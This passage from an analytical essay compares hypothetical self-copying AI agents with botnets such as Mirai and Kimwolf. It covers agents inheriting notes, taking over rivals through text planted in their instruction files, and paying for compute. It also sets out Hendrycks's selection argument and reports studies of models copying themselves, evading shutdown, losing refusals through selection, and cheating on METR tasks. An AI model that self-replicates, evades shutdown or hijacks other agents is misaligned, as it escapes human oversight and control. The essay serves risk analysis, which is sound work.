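Inheriting notes can speed up adaptation considerably, because a copy doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation or a programmer. It can also weaken selection. Suppose a useful note lets an agent make 50% more copies, but a third of those copies lose or garble it. For every copy made by an agent without the note, an agent with it then makes 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 copy that still has the note, so agents with the note don't gain on agents without it. Agents could also share notes with unrelated agents, which would spread a useful trait without any agent's descendants becoming more common.

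No one knows how quickly notes would deteriorate. The longest line of descent in Guan and colleagues' runs had seven generations, too few to show much. Air and colleagues tested successive copies of a larger Qwen model, and the success rate fell from 19% at the first target to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Each target had a different flaw, so the decline may reflect harder targets rather than worse copies.

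### Rivals that can negotiate

A Mirai bot that found a rival on a camera could remove it or leave it alone. Botnet operators had more options, such as leasing infected boxes to others, as Kimwolf's operators did. AI agents could make similar deals themselves, for each machine separately.

AI agents might also lose less by sharing a host than miners do. A chip that has loaded an AI model can answer several requests together in much less time than it would take to run each separately, and two agents that use the same model could share one copy of it. In the two-infection model, a weaker variant can survive when infected hosts admit a second infection more easily, so agents that shared hosts would replace one another more slowly.

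The same communication could also help one agent take over another. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies text that spreads between agents when they save it in files that they later read as part of their instructions. An agent that changed a rival's notes this way would gain the host, the installed model and perhaps the rival's accounts without deleting anything. Securing the machine against ordinary break-ins wouldn't prevent this, because the text could arrive in a file or message that the rival was supposed to read.

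Competition between AI agents would be hard to measure if they merged. *Personality self-replicators* points out that these agents could split and combine freely, with no sharp boundaries between species. If two agents pooled their notes and continued as one, neither would clearly have displaced the other, and comparing their shares would be much less meaningful.

Whether agents would bargain or fight is mostly guesswork, because none of these studies put two competing lineages on the same network. Pan and colleagues did see some agents stop processes that interfered with starting a copy. These agents had no list of rivals and no instruction to remove any, so an agent might shut down another simply because both needed the same port or memory.

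### Paying for computing power

A Mirai bot costs its operator almost nothing to run, because the infected device's owner pays for the electricity and the connection. An agent that rents a single A100 GPU would pay $24 to $48 a day, roughly ten to twenty times what the 222 servers in one React2Shell mining account were together expected to earn in a day.

Stolen computing power is free, but cheap devices supply very little of it. According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou and Freeman estimated that two million boxes, about the size of the Kimwolf botnet, could run 133,000 copies of their 26-billion-parameter model, with a combined capacity of about 40 H100 data-centre chips. This estimate may be too high, because it assumes a higher speed than the 0.39 tokens a second they measured.

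At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour, or about $34,000 to $54,000 for two weeks. Customers paid up to $95 to use one American home IP address for that long. At that top price, renting out about 350 to 570 infected boxes would pay for the H100s, which would give the model as much computing power as all two million boxes. An agent that infected TV boxes would therefore do better to rent them out, as Kimwolf's operators did, and run its model elsewhere. It would then compete with ordinary botnets for the same boxes.

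An AI agent that buys computing power is vulnerable because a cloud company can close its account. In 2024, as Air and colleagues recount, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. Stopping such agents from spending money on chips is probably easier than stopping them from making it through fraud, which may be hard. Even if some avoided every check, they would struggle to outbid legitimate companies for large amounts of hardware.

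There is little evidence on whether agents can support themselves. *Personality self-replicators* says that many attempts to fund them through prediction markets, freelance work and new cryptocurrencies have failed, but some have succeeded. An agent that only has to store its text files might manage with free hosting, but it would still need access to a good model.

Having to pay for upkeep changes which variants win. A copy that can't pay stops running, just as if somebody had cleaned its host, so a variant that spreads quickly but earns little could have an R0 below 1. Earnings would also fall as more copies ran the same scam or did the same kind of work. That would favour rare variants with an unusual source of income and slow the leading variant before it ran out of machines. An agent that had to pay for its upkeep would be less likely than Mozi to last for years after its operator's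 arrest.

### Who does the selecting

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will tend to produce selfish AI systems. By selfish, he means behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whatever the system intends. He argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they vary, newer ones resemble the ones they are based on, and some spread more than others. He expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to adopt the systems that give them an edge and to supervise them less and less. Over time, he expects the systems that are best at getting themselves kept and copied to become common, including those that do so by deceiving people or gaining power over them.

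The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this looks more like domestication, because developers choose which systems to keep and can choose docile ones, as breeders did with dogs. Even fierce competition between companies needn't produce selfish systems if customers want obedient ones. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision, like domestic animals gone feral, could be very dangerous.

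Their reply depends on developers being able to measure what they are selecting for, and the evidence that they can is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards models for convincing their developers that they have solved a problem. METR found that agents often cheated on its hardest tasks. This is still domestication, but developers are partly rewarding the wrong trait. Developers have also become less concerned about replication. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI no longer treats it as a reason to hold back a release, and that Anthropic has dropped it from the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards.

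An agent that escaped would still have the weights its developers trained, including any tendency to refuse harmful tasks. Selection could work against that tendency through the agent's instructions, which are easier to change than its weights. At the first target, the larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and Air and colleagues found that refusals depended partly on how they described the task. An agent whose instructions never led to a refusal would make 2.6 times as many copies from the same number of attempts, an advantage of about 0.97 per generation. This is close to the 0.9 for the corrected version of Code Red. Hendrycks's argument is strongest here, where copies multiply without a developer and a safety trait directly reduces their number.

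Defenders also do a lot of selecting. Internet providers probably caused much of Mirai's decline, and police removed RapperBot and most of Kimwolf. Unlike a developer, who chooses which systems to copy, a defender removes whatever is easiest to find and disable. This can produce programs that are harder to remove, as when Kimwolf's operators moved their server addresses to a blockchain. It can also produce quieter programs, like the ActiveMQ intruder's tools, which may do less visible damage but aren't any more obedient.

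The malware record gives only limited support to the idea that aggression helps replicators succeed, because removing rivals decided few if any contests. It offers little evidence about deceiving or overpowering people, because botnet programs did neither on their own initiative. A self-copying agent might gain more from cooperating with people than from attacking rivals, particularly if it has to earn money to keep running. One commenter on *Personality self-replicators* expects most such agents to be ones people are glad to trade with, since honest trade is a much larger part of the economy than crime. That seems plausible for agents that can open accounts and sign contracts, but less so for those that have to hide.

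### Outside tests

Nobody appears to have reported self-copying AI agents competing with one another outside tests. No confirmed case seems to exist of even one spreading across the internet on its own, though an agent designed to stay hidden could have gone unnoticed.

AI agents have broken into real systems. In July 2026, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and treated real systems as part of the exercise. The same month, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) says that an autonomous agent system carried it out from start to finish, using tens of thousands of actions. Neither account mentions an agent installing copies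 of itself.

An agent that can replicate won't necessarily try to. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Another group, however, found that over half the models it tested tried to copy themselves under certain pressures at work. An agent could also spread because a person told it to, and botnet operators already have reasons to do that.

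A contest between agents would also be harder to measure than one between botnets. Mirai's bots all scanned in a recognisable way, but the agents in Air and colleagues' tests transferred their files by several methods and set up each copy differently. For agents that rely on commercial models, the best record would be the providers' logs, which might show many accounts using nearly identical instructions.
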